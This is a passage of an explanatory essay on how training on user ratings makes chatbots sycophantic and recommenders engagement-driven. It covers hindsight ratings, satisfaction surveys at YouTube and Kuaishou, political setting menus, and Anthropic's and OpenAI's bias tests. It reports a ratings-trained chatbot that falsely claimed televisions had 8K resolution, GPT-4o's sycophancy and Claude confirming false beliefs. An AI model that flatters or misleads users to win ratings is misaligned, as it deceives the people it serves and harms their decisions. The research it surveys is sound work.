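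When the researchers trained a chatbot on immediate ratings, its ratings rose but customers' outcomes got worse, until the average outcome score was negative. In one case, such a chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. Training on hindsight ratings improved both ratings and outcomes.

Language models played the customers and evaluators during training, so the researchers also recruited 200 people to each shop with one of the two finished chatbots. Participants rated the chatbot right after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again. Finally, buyers chose whether to return the product.

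| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Outcome score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that compared the two chatbots using only first ratings would have found almost no difference between them.

The method worked partly because the researchers gave each shopper a requirement that the product either met or didn't. To simulate the consequences of an answer about rent control, a model would have to predict what rent control does, which is what tenants and landlords disagree about. A slanted simulation would produce slanted feedback. Training that made the model more honest about televisions reduced its sycophancy only slightly. On a separate test where lower scores are better, the original model scored 0.685, the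 version trained on immediate ratings 0.700 and the hindsight version 0.667.

Companies can also wait to collect feedback until an answer has had real consequences. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and said it would change its methods to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". It didn't explain how it would measure this, and a flattering chatbot might do well if the measure were how often people came back.

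A later survey would miss people who had stopped using the chatbot. Suppose 100 users get good advice and 100 get bad advice, and a month later 80 of the first group and 40 of the second still use the chatbot. If all 120 answer honestly, two-thirds will say they got good advice, although only half of the original 200 did. Waiting also delays training. Some users, like those who thanked Claude for confirming false beliefs, may never find out that the advice was bad.

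### Giving raters facts, time and better questions

Developers can instead help raters judge well the first time, by showing them evidence or giving them longer to think. Even a partial improvement can be enough. In the earlier example of a balanced and an agreeing answer, lowering the weight on momentary appeal from 0.5 to 0.25 put the balanced answer ahead.

Careful ratings cost more, but a developer may need fewer of them. If raters in that example responded only to considered value, 100 comparisons would put the balanced answer ahead by about 0.6, with a standard error of about 0.2. That is enough to rank the two answers correctly almost every time. However, a developer would learn little from 100 comparisons of one pair of answers about the many other questions people ask.

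The wording of the question matters too. People tend to see an answer that argues only their side as fair, so a developer could ask Ana to name the answer's strongest argument for the landlords, or ask landlords whether the answer states their case properly.

YouTube already asks evaluators specific questions about some videos. *On YouTube's recommendation system* describes how they follow public guidelines to assess how authoritative a video is, considering whether it delivers what it promises, what expertise its goal requires and what reputation the speaker has.

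Expertise helps only if raters look for the right problem. The testers who felt something was slightly off about the sycophantic GPT-4o were experienced model designers who knew OpenAI's written rules well. But OpenAI hadn't explicitly asked them to check for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. The company has since proposed an optional early testing phase for users who want to give direct feedback. These volunteers may notice more than ordinary users but may also want different things.

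Informing raters also gives the developer influence over their judgments. If the developer chooses a one-sided set of studies on rent control, for example, that will skew the ratings. Giving raters more time may not remove partisanship, if Milli and colleagues are right that people favour their own political side partly on purpose.

### Adding satisfaction surveys to clicks

Feeds can combine a small number of survey answers with a large number of clicks. YouTube added watch time to its recommendations in 2012 because people often clicked on videos that turned out not to be what they wanted, and views immediately fell by 20 percent. The company later began asking some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and it counts time as "valued watchtime" only if the video gets four or five. Since most people don't answer, YouTube trains a model to predict how they would have rated the video.

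Google researchers have published two experiments with such predictions on a large, unnamed platform. In 2020, Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues reported in *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* that users answered only about 2 percent of surveys, and answered more often when they were satisfied. To correct for this, the researchers predicted how likely each person was to answer and gave more weight to answers from people who rarely did.

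Suppose a company surveys 1,000 regular viewers and 1,000 occasional ones. Thirty regulars answer, and 24 of them (80 percent) are satisfied. Ten occasional viewers answer, and 4 of them (40 percent) are satisfied. In total, 28 of the 40 answers, or 70 percent, are positive. If the company counts each regular's answer as about 33 people and each occasional viewer's as 100, the estimate falls to 60 percent. That is correct if those who answered are typical of their groups, but still too high if dissatisfied people within a group are less likely to answer.

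When the researchers used the corrected predictions to rank real recommendations, unsatisfying engagement fell overall. It fell most among people who rarely answered surveys and rose slightly among those who answered most often.

The second experiment, which Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender*, ran for over a month, used predicted satisfaction as part of the training reward. The researchers had found that people who finished the same share of an item often gave it quite different ratings. They therefore multiplied engagement by s, the predicted probability that the user was satisfied, and gave no reward at all if s was too low:

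reward = engagement × s if s is above 0.75, and 0 otherwise

Suppose Ana would watch an angry video for 10 minutes with s = 0.6, or a calm explainer for 6 minutes with s = 0.9. Multiplying minutes by s gives 6 for the angry video and 5.4 for the explainer, so the angry video still ranks higher. With the cutoff, the angry video scores 0. In the live tests, multiplication alone reduced unsatisfying engagement but didn't significantly increase satisfied engagement.

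With the cutoff, satisfied engagement rose by 0.23 percent and unsatisfying engagement fell by 0.93 percent. Both figures rely on a separate model's estimates of satisfaction, but users' direct reactions also improved. Five-star survey answers rose by 0.48 percent, one- and two-star answers fell by 1.89 percent, and users dismissed 3.03 percent fewer items.

More recent systems use the same idea. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes one at the Chinese video company Kuaishou. It shows a survey on about 0.5 percent of video views, and fewer than 2 percent of those surveys get a click, so fewer than one view in 10,000 produces an answer. To keep clicks and watch time from outweighing the answers, the researchers used a separate part of the model for the survey data. In a seven-day test in two settings,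 satisfied answers rose by 0.9 and 0.5 percent, and watch time rose by about half a percent in both.

Kuaishou asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" while the video is still playing, sometimes after only seven seconds. The answer is a stated preference, but it may reflect a momentary want as much as a click does. Li and colleagues cite the agreement between these answers and users' behaviour as evidence that the answers are valid. Some agreement is reassuring, but answers that matched behaviour perfectly would provide no information beyond the behaviour itself.

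Predicted survey ratings can also favour what people already know. Ren, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning to Alleviate Familiarity Bias in Video Recommendation* that users tend to rate familiar content higher, so models trained on their ratings recommend more of it. YouTube now divides a video's predicted rating by the average prediction for equally familiar content. If a video from Ana's usual channel has a predicted rating of 4.4 and equally familiar videos average 4.4, its score is 1. A video from a new channel with a predicted rating of 4.0, where equally unfamiliar videos average 3.6, scores 1.11 and ranks higher.

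In YouTube's tests, this correction shifted viewing towards new content while total watch time stayed about the same. However, it treats all of the extra preference for familiar channels as bias, although people may watch a channel often because it suits them. A new channel may also have the same slant as the old one.

Researchers are applying similar methods to AI answers. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) describes two datasets that pair users' behaviour with their satisfaction scores for AI-written search overviews. One dataset comes from a user study and the other from a search company.

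Surveys don't necessarily reduce engagement. Watch time rose slightly in Kuaishou's test, and YouTube says its watch time rose by 0.5 percent over two and a half months when it demoted salacious, tabloid-style videos. But companies have little reason to launch or publicise changes that lose them viewers, so published results probably understate the risk to engagement.

A YouTube help page now lists maximising long-term viewer satisfaction as one of the recommendation system's two goals. For news, though, the company gives its evaluators' judgments priority over satisfaction, since someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. If a viewer gives five stars to videos that support their views, a system that maximises satisfaction will recommend more of them.

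### Letting users choose their settings

A chatbot could ask Ana what she wants instead of inferring her taste from her ratings. The political scientist Andrew Hall argues for this in *Don’t Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*. Hall thinks chatbots shouldn't guess users' politics and quietly adapt, because people who ask political questions may be ambivalent, angry or testing the chatbot. A model that guesses what they want to hear will tend to agree with them, and they won't know which views it left out.

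Hall proposes letting users openly choose a political perspective. The Trump administration's guidance allows this, since it tells developers not to build in partisan judgments unless users prompt those judgments or can readily see them. Hall's prototype first gives a neutral answer, then offers a menu of perspectives such as libertarian or MAGA.

Hall, who discloses consulting income from Meta and a16z crypto, also sketches three designs for ordinary chatbots and points out their drawbacks:

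- The chatbot answers and then offers a partisan analysis. This interrupts people least, but they may rarely accept.
- It shows answers from several perspectives side by side. Users see that people disagree, but they have more to read, and someone has to pick the perspectives.
- Users choose a perspective before they start. This is the most explicit choice, but it is a nuisance for people who seldom discuss politics, and they may forget what they chose.

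Hall argues for these designs but doesn't test them on users. In the news app with sliders, hardly anyone used the other side's version. A menu would show Ana which slant she was getting, but it might not lead her to read both sides.

A setting can also go out of date. If Ana picks a tenants' perspective during one angry week and never looks at the menu again, the chatbot will keep treating a momentary want as a lasting one. Occasionally asking her to choose again, as the Facebook buttons did for news pages, would reduce this problem.

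An unused setting is hard to interpret, because people may not know it exists, may not need it or may prefer the default. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) reports a survey of 274 people that tried to separate these explanations. Its figures for how many people used a control include only those who knew about it and had received unwanted recommendations. A chatbot company that ignored this distinction might conclude that users were happy with its political defaults when they didn't know they could change them.

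Settings could also make ratings more informative. If Ana chooses a setting that asks for both sides and then gives a thumbs-up to a one-sided answer, the developer can see that her two preferences conflict, though it still has to decide which one to follow. OpenAI already lets users write custom instructions for ChatGPT, and after the GPT-4o episode it promised a choice of default personalities and a way to steer conversations with real-time feedback.

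### Written standards of even-handedness

A developer can also decide in advance how a chatbot should handle politics, and limit how far users' ratings can change that. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists traits that the company rewards during training. One is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. Claude should also be able to pass the Ideological Turing Test by describing each side's views in terms that side would recognise and support.

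How firmly such a standard limits the influence of ratings depends on how the developer combines the two. Suppose users rate an agreeing answer 0.7 and a balanced one 0.5, while the answers score 0.2 and 0.9 on the standard. If the developer adds the two scores but weights the standard at only 0.2, the agreeing answer wins by 0.74 to 0.68. If the developer first rejects every answer that scores below 0.5 on the standard, the agreeing answer is rejected however highly users rate it.

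To measure even-handedness, Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, each pair approaching a topic from opposite political sides. An AI grader checked whether the two answers were equally helpful, detailed and well supported. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94, compared with 97 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4. Those models are no longer the latest. Anthropic reports in the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 that these newer models generally perform similarly to its earlier ones on requests involving bias and integrity.

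A high score for even-handedness doesn't mean that each answer is balanced. Only 46 percent of Opus 4.1's answers, and 35 percent of Sonnet 4.5's, acknowledged opposing views. Some requests asked for a persuasive essay, so a one-sided answer could be what the user wanted. But the measure detects favouritism between the sides, so a chatbot that flattered liberals and conservatives equally could also score highly.

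OpenAI's standard addresses agreement more directly. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions, which cover 100 topics from five political angles each. An AI grader looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully when the user hasn't asked for that
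- refusing to discuss politics without a good reason

Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than earlier models, whose worst scores were 0.107 (GPT-4o) and 0.138 (o3). All the models did worse on emotionally charged questions, especially liberal ones.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's real answers show signs of political bias. That estimate covers all answers, including those about recipes and spreadsheets. If one answer in a hundred were political, up to 1 percent of political answers could be biased.

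AI graders make these tests easy to repeat, but their judgments also need checking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92 percent of Anthropic's even-handedness judgments, while human graders in a similar test agreed on 85 percent. However, graders that agree may be making the same mistake. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers when one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

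Written standards avoid the problem of sparse and biased feedback, but they rely on the developer's judgment, which can be criticized as paternalistic. Under one of Anthropic's traits, Claude should not take strong partisan stances on issues where "reasonable people can disagree", so someone at Anthropic has to decide which issues those are. Under another, Claude should not push people to challenge their perspectives, so if Ana asked about rent control, it might explain the landlords' case but wouldn't urge her to reconsider her own view.

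Governments can also influence these decisions. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic publicised its work on neutrality as the Trump administration stepped up its campaign against "woke AI". Anthropic published its standard and test questions, which at least lets outsiders see what the company chose and run the test themselves. A company could also give users a say by training for maximum equal approval.
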